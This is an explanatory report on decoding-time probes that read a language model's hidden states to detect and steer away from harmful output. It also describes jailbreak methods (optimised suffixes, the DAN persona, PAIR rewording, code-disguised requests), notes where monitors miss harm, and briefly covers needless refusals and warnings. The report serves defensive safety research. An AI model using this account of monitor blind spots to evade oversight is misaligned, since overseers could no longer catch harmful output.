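# Decoding-Time Probes for Detecting Harmful Output and Steering Text Generation

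## How a language model picks tokens, and where a probe fits

A decoding-time safety probe is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model while the model writes. It takes the model's internal state as input and scores the unfinished text, or the words that might come next. That score changes which word the model picks, without retraining the model. Researchers have used such probes against toxic language and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful answer out of a model trained to refuse.

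Most of the evidence comes from four designs. *Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) presents RDS, which was built for text-only chatbots. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), with the same lead author, extends the idea to models that also accept images. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SASA, which targets toxic text. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) presents value-filtered decoding, the most recent rule for using the score.

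### One generation step

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. First comes prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt. Then comes decoding, in which it writes the response token by token. At every position each layer of the network computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that summarises the text up to that point. The last layer's vector at the latest position, $h$, determines what can come next. The model multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $l_j$ into probabilities:

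$$p_j = \frac{\exp(l_j/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Setting the temperature $T$ below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. The probabilities the unmodified model assigns this way form the base distribution.

Suppose a toy vocabulary has four tokens, "Sure", "I", "As" and "banana", with logits 4, 3, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$, their probabilities are about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. Greedy decoding always picks "Sure". Plain sampling picks it about 70% of the time, but starts the response with "banana" about once in eighty draws. Top-k sampling is meant to prevent such unlikely picks. It keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With $k = 2$, "Sure" has probability 0.73 and "I" has probability 0.27.

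Cutting off the tail of improbable tokens also removes some toxic language, but not reliably. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, found that GPT-2's toxic tokens were mostly among the improbable ones after ordinary story prompts, but among the most probable after toxic prompts. In the second case truncation keeps the toxic tokens, so another method has to separate them from the rest.

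One piece of engineering matters for everything that follows. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the model stores two vectors per layer for every earlier position, a key and a value, which later positions draw on. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, write the process as

$$o_{t+1}, H_{t+1} = \mathrm{LM}(x_t, H_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the newest token, $H_t$ the key-value cache and $o_{t+1}$ the vector from which the next logits come. Only the newest token needs a pass through the network. The cache therefore also lets a system try a token out: run the model one step further on top of the stored text, inspect the resulting hidden state, and throw it away if another token turns out better.

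### Why a check before or after writing falls short

A refusal is usually recognisable from its first words ("I'm sorry", "As an AI"), and a jailbreak succeeds by making other openings more probable. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) examined the chat model Vicuna-7B under an attack that appends a machine-optimised string to the request. "Sure" dominated the next-token probabilities, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the top tokens, so a refusal was unlikely but still possible.

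Forcing a response to open with a set phrase can greatly change how often a model complies with harmful requests. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. When responses had to begin with "I'm", the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen2-7B and from 85% to 38% for Vicuna-7B. The paper's usual measure is crude, since it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, but drops that large are hard to explain by the measure alone. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes the opposite effect, in which a model whose response already starts with "Sure" will probably go on to comply.

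A filter on the prompt has to decide before the model generates any tokens. Zeng and colleagues argue in the RDS paper that such a filter depends on how the user phrases the request, so new jailbreaks get past it, and that deciding once, this early, also blocks harmless requests. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that using separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer missed harm that was apparent only from the two together. They replaced the pair with one classifier for the whole exchange. Hired testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and found 2 in 226,000 on the new one. That is roughly half the rate, though two cases are few to base a rate on.

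Checking only the finished answer, by contrast, can come too late. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that most open guard models (separate language models that label text as safe or unsafe) classify a response only once it is complete. By then, a user watching the words appear has already read them. The system can also do little at that point except block the response, and Einbinder and colleagues note that this kind of safety gate leaves open what the model should write instead.

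Checking only the opening words is also not enough, because models sometimes refuse and then answer anyway. Zeng and colleagues saw this in their RDS pilot experiments, and the guard model *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) explicitly counts such responses as unsafe. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) provides some direct evidence for checking during decoding. It reports that checks at a random fifth of the decoding steps caught jailbreaks substantially better than one check at the end. These checks used a loss computed with a safety-tuned copy of the model, not a classifier on hidden states, so the result supports checking during decoding more than it supports using such a classifier.

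### The probe's loop

A probe attaches where the logits come from, at the hidden state, usually in the last layer. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression: a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, fitted on hidden states from labelled examples. For a candidate token $c$ after the text $x_{1:t}$, the score is

$$s(c) = w^\top h(x_{1:t}, c) + b$$

where $h(x_{1:t}, c)$ is the hidden state the model would have if $c$ were the next token. Computing that state in advance is the look-ahead. A full steering loop then runs as follows.

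1. The model computes its base distribution, and the system keeps a candidate set, often the top $k$ tokens.
2. For each candidate, a look-ahead produces the hidden state that would follow.
3. The probe scores each of those states.
4. A rule combines the scores, with or without the base probabilities, and picks one candidate.
5. The system appends the chosen token to the response, updates the cache and starts again, until the model emits its end marker or reaches a length limit.

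The designs differ mainly in step 4. RDS and SafeSteer re-rank the candidates by score, SASA adds a scaled score to the logits, and value-filtered decoding discards candidates whose score falls below a threshold and samples from the rest.

The RDS paper illustrates the loop with the question "What's the best way of stealing a car?" The answer begins "The best way of stealing a car is", as if to comply, then continues "not advisable", followed by the legal risks and some lawful ways to get around. A prompt filter would have had to accept or reject the whole question. Here the partial response, the answer as written so far, seemed to be complying until a later choice of token redirected it. The designers picked this single example themselves, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how often it works.

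### Guard models, steering vectors and expert models

Three other families of methods outwardly resemble probes. The most similar is the guard model. *HaloGuard 2.0* runs a separate network of 0.8 billion parameters over the prompt and the response, and applies a linear classifier to that network's last hidden state after every token. A probe uses the same formula but reuses hidden states that the writing model has already computed, whereas a guard model has to process the text again with its own weights. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) puts the serving overhead of its probe below 0.5%. That figure is for monitoring text as the model writes it, and look-aheads for several candidates per token require further computation.

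An appendix to *CARE* (2025) describes a version of the loop that uses a guard model, rather than a probe, to score each of the $k$ candidates. Other systems use probes without steering. The probes that Cunningham and colleagues trained read the writing model's hidden states to flag an exchange, and *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks how those states change across tokens to intercept a jailbreak. This report focuses on systems that both read the writing model's hidden states and change its choice of token.

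A steering vector changes the hidden states. Researchers estimate a direction by contrasting, for example, toxic with non-toxic text, and add a multiple of it to the hidden states during generation, which changes every later computation. A probe leaves the hidden states alone and acts on the choice of token. Papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) cites SASA under both headings, although SASA only adjusts logits and so belongs with the probes. SafeSteer combines the two methods. When it classifies an input as harmful, it adds a vector at prefill to bring safe tokens into the top $k$, and its probe re-ranks the top $k$ during decoding. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated method,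 also called SafeSteer, that uses one steering vector for each category of harm.

Expert methods take their safety signal from a second language model's choice of words. For SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the original model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each step the method considers tokens that rank high in both models and weights them by

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr)$$

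where $p$ is the original model's probability and $p'$ the expert's, before rescaling to sum to 1. If the request is harmless the two should roughly agree and little changes; if it is a jailbreak, the expert's preference for "Sorry" pulls the mixture towards a refusal. The method applies this to the first few tokens only, since mixing throughout would make the answers overcautious and slow. (The RDS paper files SafeDecoding among defences that judge a complete output. That is a mistake, as it acts at the very start.)

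To avoid fine-tuning a copy of the large model, SecDecoding takes a small model and a safety-tuned version of it, subtracts the logits of the first from those of the second, and adds the scaled difference to the large model's logits. The scale grows as the two small models diverge and shrinks as generation proceeds, halving about every 14 tokens at the published settings. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model* (2026), a later method of this kind, uses a single neuron to gate the expert model's influence. All these methods need at least one extra language model during generation, whereas a linear probe needs a list of weights.

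### Earlier work on GPT-2

The ingredients of these methods predate the concern with jailbreaks and come from research on controlled text generation around 2019 to 2022, when the typical model was GPT-2 and the typical safety goal was less toxic text. The Plug and Play method (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues already put a one-layer classifier on the model's hidden states, but used its gradients to alter the key-value cache, with 3 to 10 updates per token. It was used mainly to control topic and sentiment, but also for detoxification. It was slow. *Leashing the Inner Demons*, by Xu and colleagues, measured 0.330 seconds per token against 0.043 for plain GPT-2 Large. GeDi and DExperts changed the output probabilities instead of the model's internals. As Ko and colleagues describe them, GeDi used language models trained for particular attributes as discriminators, and DExperts combined a non-toxic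 "expert" with a toxic "anti-expert", an arrangement that SecDecoding's pair of small models resembles. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) contributed the idea of using a classifier to estimate from a partial text the probability that the finished text will have some attribute $a$. Bayes' rule then gives the new distribution, $P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$, which Yang and Klein computed for the 200 most probable tokens. They tested it on rhyming couplets, topics and formality, not on toxicity, but with "safe" in place of $a$ the first factor is the quantity that value-filtered decoding estimates. *Leashing the Inner Demons* re-ranked GPT-2's top $k$ tokens with a deliberately toxic copy of the model, on the reasoning that ordinary sampling could have produced any of those tokens. SafeSteer relies on the same reasoning for its fluency.

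### The argument in five premises

The case for steering with a probe depends on five claims. The first four must be true for the method to work, and the fifth for anyone to want to use it.

1. While a model writes, its hidden states carry safety information that a small classifier can extract. The RDS and SafeSteer papers both start from plots of hidden states in which refusals and harmful answers occupy different regions during the first few tokens.
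2. The score of a candidate indicates which continuation is safer. This asks for more than the first premise. A classifier might separate dangerous conversations from harmless ones very well and still be useless for choosing between two next words in the same conversation.
3. A safe candidate is available. The probe can only choose from what the model proposes, and Zeng and colleagues concede that RDS may fail when no refusal appears in the top $k$.
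4. Choosing that candidate leads to a response that is safe as a whole and still reads well. The argument for fluency is that every candidate was already probable under the base distribution. The argument for safety is repetition: one safe token guarantees nothing about the next, so the probe checks again at every step.
5. All this is cheap. Scoring a hidden state takes little more than one multiplication of vectors. Obtaining the hidden state is another matter, since with ten candidates per step a 300-token answer calls for 3,000 look-aheads. SafeSteer runs them through the key-value cache, and RDS replaces the full computation with a draft head, a small network that predicts the main model's next hidden state.

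## What the probe's score measures

Papers on decoding-time probes usually call the probe's output a "harmfulness" score, which can refer to three different quantities. A probe that measures one of them well may measure the other two poorly. The first is whether the request is harmful, which a classifier can detect from the hidden state after the prompt. The second is whether the partial response already contains something a reader would object to. The third is the probability that the finished response will be unsafe, which is one minus the value (the probability that it will be safe).

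These quantities come apart as soon as the model starts writing. Suppose a user asks how to steal a car.

| Partial response | Recognition of a harmful request | Harm in the text so far | Risk of an unsafe finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help you steal a car" | Yes | None | Low |
| "Sure, here are the steps:" | Usually | None | High |
| "I'm sorry, I can't. In general, though, thieves begin by" | Usually | Little | High, but low after the first sentence |
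| Working instructions, after a jailbreak that disguised the request as a coding task | Perhaps not | High | Near certain |

A classifier that has only learned harmful vocabulary may flag a refusal that names the crime, although a reader would find nothing wrong with it. The same classifier may miss "Sure, here are the steps:", where only the likely continuation is dangerous. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, found that searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" misclassified answers that refuse and then comply, so they used a guard model to judge responses to harmful requests.

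A model's recognition of harmful intent can also stay the same while the safety of its response changes. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied methods that speed up a language model by skipping some layers for some tokens. Harmful intent was detectable in the earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could determine whether the response was safe. One of these methods raised the share of harmful responses on a jailbreak benchmark from 8.33% to 41.67%. A probe on the earlier layers could have classified the requests correctly without detecting this increase.

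### The RDS and SafeSteer probe

RDS and SafeSteer use the same kind of probe. It takes the final-layer hidden state $h$, subtracts the average training state $m$, projects the result onto a few principal components (the directions along which the training states vary most), and applies logistic regression:

$$v = C^\top (h - m), \qquad s = w^\top v + b$$

The columns of $C$ are the components, of which SafeSteer uses four, and the fit determines $w$ and $b$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $s = (Cw)^\top h$ plus a constant, so the probe is still a single direction in the space of hidden states. The projection restricts which direction the fit can find. This is a sensible precaution with so few examples, because a flat boundary in a space of several thousand dimensions can almost always separate 200 points, however they are labeled.

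The design comes from Zheng and colleagues, who wanted to understand how safety prompts work. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions around a shared verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, so that neither format nor length would reveal which questions were harmful. They then fitted two regressions on the hidden state of the last input token, one to predict whether the question was harmful and the other to predict how often the model refused it in 20 attempts. Safety prompts moved the hidden states for both harmful and harmless questions toward refusal, but did not make the two kinds of question noticeably easier to tell apart.

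For RDS, Zeng and colleagues reused the 200 questions and trained the probe on the hidden states at prefill, without using any responses. SafeSteer also trains its probe on prefill states, using 200 harmless examples from a general-ability benchmark and 200 harmful ones from a safety benchmark. The two sets have no shared verbs or matched formats, so the probe may partly have learned to tell the benchmarks apart.

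Both probes are therefore built to measure recognition. Zeng and colleagues define the SafeSteer score as the probability "of the query being harmful". During generation, however, both methods score each candidate token's look-ahead state and treat the result as that token's harmfulness. The RDS paper inconsistently describes its method as evaluating input and output together in one passage and as "disregarding inputs" in another. The method cannot disregard the input, because the hidden state after a candidate token summarises both the prompt and the response.

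### Refusals that look harmful

Both papers include a pilot study that applies a probe fitted on requests to the hidden states of responses. For RDS, Zeng and colleagues sampled one answer per question from five chat models and plotted the hidden states of the first three tokens and the last token. After harmless questions, almost all the early states lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. After harmful questions, the probe misclassified refusals, placing their opening tokens on the harmful side even though a refusal is a safe response. These states drifted towards the harmless side, but "with a smaller offset than harmful tokens".

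That phrase seems to mean that refusals stayed nearer the harmful side than compliant answers did, but there were few compliant answers to compare. By the paper's count, only 14 of the 500 answers to harmful questions complied, nine from Llama 3 and five from Vicuna-7B.

SafeSteer provides clearer evidence from two models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. The study sorted their outputs into answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts and harmful answers. In the first few decoding steps, the harmful answers lay closer to the harmless side than the refusals did, so the probe gives harmful tokens lower scores, as Zeng and colleagues point out. The effect was confined to those early steps, and the boundary between harmful and harmless outputs blurred towards the end of the response. The evidence is again a plot, made with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together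 but does not preserve distances, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

After a harmful request, the probe gives "I'm sorry" a higher harm score than "Sure". This is an error if the score measures harm in the text, but it makes more sense given what the probe could have learned from its training labels.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared hidden states at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. At the last token of the whole input, which includes the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Harmful instructions that the model accepted therefore clustered with other harmful instructions at the earlier position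 and with other accepted instructions at the later one.

They backed this up with an intervention. They appended a question to a harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though that push tends to make a model refuse. The two directions therefore have different effects, and the refusal direction is the more prominent one at the position where Zheng and colleagues took their hidden states.

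The RDS training questions could hardly have separated harmfulness from refusal. In the pilot, the models complied with 14 harmful questions and refused three harmless ones. In the other 983 of 1,000 cases, they refused the harmful questions and answered the harmless ones. Llama 2, Qwen2 and Vicuna-13B did so without exception, so a regression on their answers could not have distinguished a harmful question from one the model was about to refuse. A probe fitted this way probably measures, to a large extent, how much a state resembles the start of a refusal. Candidates such as "I'm sorry" would then score high.

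The score probably reflects more than whether the model is about to refuse. Zheng and colleagues also tested models that complied readily. OpenChat-3.5, for example, gave at least one compliant answer to 67% of the harmful questions over 20 attempts. The researchers could still generally separate harmful from harmless questions at the last input token, so that position carries some information about harmfulness beyond the coming refusal.

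### Why both methods pick the higher score

If refusals score higher, a method designed to produce refusals has to favour high scores. SafeSteer does this explicitly by sampling the next token from the softmax of the candidates' scores, so a higher "harmful score" makes a token more likely. For example, if "I" scored 2.0 and "Sure" scored 0.5 after a request for help with a theft, the softmax would give "I" a probability of 0.82 and "Sure" 0.18.

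The RDS paper is inconsistent about whether to choose candidates with low or high scores. It describes a method that "prioritizes the token with lower harmfulness" and aims to minimise the sum of the scores, but its selection formula takes the candidate with the maximum score. Choosing the maximum of a score that rises with harmfulness fits both the pilot study and the reported drop in harmful answers. The phrase "lower harmfulness" is then best read as describing the intended result rather than the score. Alternatively, the regression may have coded harmless questions as 1, so that a high score meant harmless. That fits the pilot study badly, because if refusals lie nearer the harmful side, choosing the most harmless-looking candidate would favour compliance.

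The rule has another consequence, which matters for how one reads the probe's accuracy. Write the score of candidate $c$ after prompt $x$ as a part that all candidates share plus a part that differs between them, $s(x,c) = a(x) + d(x,c)$. Then

$$\frac{e^{a(x)+d(x,c)}}{\sum_j e^{a(x)+d(x,j)}} = \frac{e^{d(x,c)}}{\sum_j e^{d(x,j)}}$$

and the shared part drops out. The same is true of taking the maximum. But the shared part is where recognition of a harmful request mostly resides, since the request is the same for every candidate. So the RDS probe's perfect separation of its training questions is no evidence that it chooses tokens well. What decides the choice is the difference between candidates, which neither probe was fitted to predict.

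This also weakens an inference in the RDS paper. The probe's score at the last token did not distinguish harmful complete answers from harmless ones, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the probe should score answers step by step. Repeated scoring helps only if each score is a noisy measure of harm, and by the end of an answer, resemblance to an opening refusal may have little to do with harm.

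### The score on a harmless request

Because the shared part drops out, the rule acts just as strongly on a harmless request as on a harmful one. If the two candidates score −4.0 and −5.5, both far on the harmless side, the softmax still gives them 0.82 and 0.18. The method favours the continuation that looks most like a response to a harmful request, even when none of them looks like one.

Refusals of harmless requests stayed level or fell for all five models under RDS, and fell for all three under SafeSteer. If the score measured only refusal, they should have risen, at least where a refusal was among the candidates. Refusals may seldom be among the candidates after a harmless question, so the rule has none to promote, but that would only explain why refusals stayed level, not why they fell. Another possible explanation is that the direction that separates "I'm sorry" from "Sure" after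 a harmful request may separate something quite different after a harmless one.

An example in the RDS paper hints that a high score might favour the language of refusals, though one example cannot establish this. Asked for the best way of stealing a car in the video game *Grand Theft Auto 4*, the model under RDS answers that this is possible "but it is illegal and not endorsed by Rockstar Games", and then explains how to do it. The four competing defences shown all refuse. The RDS answer is useful, but its warning is out of place in a question about a game, and is the sort of phrase one would expect if the rule favoured refusal language.

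Even recognition becomes less reliable on questions of this type. The RDS paper measures the probe by AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. On XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.83 for the Vicuna and Llama models. On other benchmarks it was 0.99 or 1.00. Zeng and colleagues suspect that harmful-sounding words mislead the model.

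The SafeSteer pilot found that requests whose harmful content was in a picture had hidden states closer to the harmless cluster than requests with the same meaning in text. The harm was the same in both cases, so the score evidently tracks how strongly the model's states represent the harm.

### Harm in the response itself

A probe fitted on requests may miss harm that becomes apparent only in the response. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this harm directly. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 response tokens and computed two directions from these averages. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers to the same requests, a pairing meant to cancel out the content of the request. They obtained the harmful answers by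 removing the model's refusal direction, which makes the model comply.

In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly at right angles, and each roughly matched its counterpart computed from the prompt. In a middle layer, all four directions were about the same. So whether a probe can separate harm from refusal depends on the layer as well as the labels.

Chua and colleagues then measured how three jailbreaks affected these directions. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR, which rewords the request, did the opposite. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, both signals were strong for DAN and PAIR and weaker for CodeAttack. This is the best evidence that hidden states reflect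 harm in the generated text even when the prompt gave no sign of it.

It also complicates the rule that a higher score is safer. For a probe on the response-side harmfulness direction, a lower score would be safer. And for DAN and PAIR, the refusal signal was strong while the model was complying, which Chua and colleagues describe as arriving too late to change the answer. A high score on a refusal-like direction could therefore accompany either a refusal or a harmful answer already under way. That would fit the blurring that SafeSteer reports after the first few steps, although the two studies used different models and measurements.

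A probe trained on response states can also measure things other than harm. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined such a classifier in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The classifier's score followed the harmfulness of the request more closely than the model's eventual behaviour. It also reflected some information about refusal, since a tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.917.

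### The value of a partial response

The value avoids much of this ambiguity because its definition refers to an outcome. Einbinder and colleagues let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the finished response $y$ to prompt $x$ is safe and 0 if it is not. The value of the first $t$ tokens is

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = P_\pi\bigl(r(x,y) = 1 \mid x, y_{1:t}\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the unmodified model, which writes the rest. In principle one could measure it by brute force: stop after token $t$, let the model finish the response 100 times, and count the safe results. If 20 of the 100 are safe, the value is about 0.2.

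For a given next token, the value is what a steering method needs in order to compare safety. Take the earlier toy model, which could start with "Sure", "I", "As" or "banana", and suppose that after a harmful request the values of these openings are 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.50. Before the first token, the value is their average, weighted by the base probabilities:

$$0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.26 \times 0.90 + 0.03 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.50 \approx 0.34$$

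Without intervention, this model would give a safe response about a third of the time. Starting the response with "I" raises that to 90%. The probe's score directly measures the effect of choosing a token, which a score for the request does not.

The value handles the hard cases correctly. A refusal that names the crime has a high value because little harm is likely to follow, while "Sure, here are the steps:" in reply to a harmful request has a low one. If an answer refuses and then complies, the value starts high and falls as the model begins to comply. The starting value depends on the model, so "I'm sorry" has a lower value when it comes from a model that often complies two sentences later. On an ordinary harmless request, nearly every candidate has a value close to 1, and a method that uses the value itself, not just the ranking, can leave the model's choice unchanged.

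The value is defined for a particular model with particular sampling settings, and it assumes that this model will write the remaining tokens without interference. If a steering method will also correct later tokens, the actual chance of a safe finish is different, and Einbinder and colleagues give it a separate symbol. The value also depends on who or what assigns $r$. In their experiments, another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged safety from a written instruction, so any blind spots in its judgments become part of the target. The value doesn't measure helpfulness, so a pointless refusal of a harmless request scores about as high as a good answer.

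### Judging an unfinished text

Nobody can observe the value directly during generation, so a probe has to estimate it. A scorer can be trained on finished responses, for which safety labels exist, and then applied to partial ones, but its scores for those may be unreliable. Reward models, for example, are trained on pairs of complete answers to give the one people prefer a higher score. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that such a model may assign any score to an unfinished answer. Training does not constrain those scores, so two models can fit the data equally well and score every partial text differently.

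Suppose, as an extreme case, that the scorer gives 0 to every unfinished answer and the correct score to every finished one. It has the same training loss as any other scorer that agrees with it on finished answers. Suppose it is then used for steering by multiplying each candidate token's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the strength. For every token except the last, $r = 0$ and the factor is 1. The system appears to be steering, but the model writes almost the entire answer as it would have without the scorer.

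The theorem shows only what is possible. In practice, a network usually gives similar texts similar scores, so its score for a nearly complete answer is unlikely to be arbitrary. The risk of an arbitrary score is greatest at the start of a response, where the text looks least like the training examples. Unfortunately, that is also where the model commits to refusing or complying.

RDS and SafeSteer have a related problem because their probes are trained on prompts without responses. The theorem does not carry over directly. It concerns a scorer flexible enough to take any value on a partial text, whereas once a four-component linear probe is fitted, the model's hidden states determine its score for every partial response. That score can still be wrong, because a direction that separates two kinds of request may not separate two continuations of the same request. The pilot studies show that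 it can also separate them with the sign reversed. Chua and colleagues found that prompt-side and response-side directions match, which gives some reason to expect a transfer, at least in the late layers.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train on partial texts and give each one the label of the complete answer it came from. The same opening can then receive conflicting labels. "Sure, here are" can begin a recipe for bread or instructions for a bomb, and even for the same request it can lead to a safe or an unsafe answer. Rashid and colleagues concede that people would find it hard to compare unfinished texts directly, but if the same opening occurs in many answers, the conflicting labels average out. If 30 of 100 answers with that opening to the same prompt are unsafe, the best prediction for the opening is a 70% chance of safety, which is an estimate of its value.

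They prove a version of this for preferences. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible scorer, applying the logistic function to the difference between two partial answers' scores gives the probability that the complete answer the first came from is preferable to the one the second came from. Whether an inherited label is correct therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Labelling the harmless opening of a harmful answer "unsafe" is an error if the score should measure harm in the text so far, but a valid observation if it should measure the risk that the complete answer will be unsafe.

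Rashid and colleagues tested a scorer trained on partial texts, using three text-generation datasets and two language models. It outperformed both ARGS, which applies a scorer trained on complete answers, and Controlled Decoding, which learns partial scores by letting the base model continue the text. They trained the scorer for general preference, not safety. Einbinder and colleagues apply the same principle to safety by training a value probe to predict, from the hidden state of a partial response, whether the final output will be safe.

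The averaged labels can still differ from the value, because they reflect the behavior of whoever wrote the training answers rather than the model that is about to continue. If a more cautious model wrote them, answers beginning with "Sure" will have turned out safe more often than they would for the model using the probe. The score will then understate the risk when a warning would be most useful. Sampling the training answers from the model itself removes that bias, but requires generating and labelling a new set for every model.

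## Training the probe and testing how well it detects harm

Safety datasets usually give each response a single label, but a probe has to score every token. Giving every token its response's label works for a value probe, which predicts how the response will end. Most detector designers instead want a score that stays low until harm appears in the text, because their systems stop a response as soon as the score crosses a threshold. If a system stopped at an opening that leads to harm 30% of the time, it would also cut off the 70% of responses that would have been harmless. For these detectors, giving every token in a harmful response the label "harmful" mislabels all the tokens before the harm begins.

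### Labels for single tokens

One remedy is to annotate the tokens themselves. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Judgment to Interference* for FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs. A language model labels each sentence, and a rule then marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. They settled on this shortcut after first looking for words whose probability differed sharply between an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model, and then asking a strong language model to mark the harmful words. Neither method gave usable labels.

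By this count, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in harmful responses to harmful prompts were harmful. The figure for words is low partly because the rule never marks "the" or "of". But even for sentences, an inherited label is wrong more than half the time.

The rule also marks harmless words as harmful. If instructions for stealing a car include the sentence "Wait until the street is empty," the rule marks "wait", "street" and "empty", though none of them is harmful. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* found "substantial noise" in FineHarm through manual inspection but gives no error rate. It also argues that harm often lies in a combination of words, in which case a single token has no stable label.

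Noisy token labels can still be better than none. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to classify whole responses, then applied it to responses that were still incomplete. It wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless responses. A model of the same size that also learned from the token labels wrongly flagged 2%, and on average it needed only the first 18% of a response. The result supports training on partial text, but both models were separate guard models tested on FineHarm itself, so it doesn't show how well a probe would do.

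*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) starts from inherited labels and cleans them during training. It keeps one prototype for harmful tokens and one for harmless tokens, each a running average of the hidden states that the probe classifies most confidently. It then gradually shifts each token's label towards the prototype that the token's hidden state resembles more. The paper measures success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful items flagged). Average F1 on response benchmarks was 80.0% with labels for whole texts only, 79.7% with raw inherited token labels added, and 81.7% with those token labels cleaned. Elsewhere the paper reports 79.7% for what appears to be the same full system, so the benefit of cleaning may be smaller than it looks.

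Xuan and colleagues also tested the probe token by token on 30 prompt-response pairs annotated by two people. It reached an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. But about 65% of those tokens were labeled unsafe, so a probe that labeled every token unsafe would have had an F1 of 79% and an accuracy of 65%.

Labels obtained by sampling have a clearer meaning. According to the SingProbe team, Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that classifies text token by token, got its labels this way. Its developers generated several continuations of each partial response, took the share of unsafe ones as the risk, and had a language model verify the result. This brute-force measurement of the value takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations per token, a single 300-token response requires generating and judging 2,400 texts.

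### Losses that spare a harmless opening

Cunningham and colleagues avoid token labels altogether and change the training loss instead. Their probe computes a logit $z_t$ at each token and averages it over the last $M = 16$ tokens to get $\bar z_t$. The loss for an exchange with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \,\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

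Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The weights $w_t$ concentrate the loss on the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly they do so.

A small example, which leaves out the averaging, shows why the probe doesn't learn to label a harmless opening "harmful". A harmful response has five tokens. The first three are a harmless opening, and the probe gives each a logit of −3, or a 5% probability of harm. The last two are harmful and have logits of 2 and 3. The softmax gives each opening token a weight of 0.0018 and the harmful tokens weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If the weights are treated as fixed, training moves each logit in proportion to its weight times its error, which is the gap between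 the predicted probability and the label. A second response is harmless, begins with the same three tokens and has logits of −3 throughout, so each of its five tokens has a weight of 0.2.

| Pull on each opening token | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "harmful", from the harmful response | 0.2 × 0.953 = 0.19 | 0.0018 × 0.953 = 0.0017 |
| Towards "harmless", from the harmless response | 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.0095 | 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.0095 |

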